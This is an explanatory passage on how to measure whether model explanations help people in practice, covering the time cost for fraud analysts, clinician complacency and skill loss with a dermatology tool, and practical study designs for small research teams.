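Reading an explanation takes time, and a study should measure how much. For the fraud analysts, real explanations added 6 to 16 seconds to the average decision, counting ten minutes for each transaction they passed to a senior colleague. Over 200 transactions, that adds 21 to 53 minutes. A hospital might accept such a delay if doctors caught more errors, but the merchant saw no benefit from it.

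People may also read explanations carefully during an hour-long study but stop reading them after a month at work. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians over time to see whether they learned when to trust the model, grew tired of explanations or got worse at diagnosing on their own. They also note that researchers have rarely measured patient outcomes.

A hospital could follow its dermatologists for about six months, testing them on old cases at the start and end, with and without the tool. Each test could include a new set of the model's mistakes. The dermatologists may have become complacent if their accuracy with the tool falls on cases the model gets wrong, and they may be losing skill if their accuracy without the tool falls. Between tests, the software can record how often they open the concept list and how long they look at it.

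Results from daily practice are harder to interpret, because doctors mainly biopsy moles that they or the software flag as suspicious. If both miss a melanoma, it may not appear in the records for years. To find such cases sooner, the hospital would have to follow up a random sample of the unflagged moles, for instance by photographing them again and having them examined by a dermatologist who hasn't seen the software's output.

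Few research teams have time for all this. *Are model explanations useful in practice* (AIhub, 2023) reports that even ordinary user studies were slow to run, and that popular explanation methods brought no improvement on the tasks that had motivated them. A small team can start with two arms, one showing only the label and the other showing readable concepts, and put most of its effort into collecting enough of the model's real mistakes.
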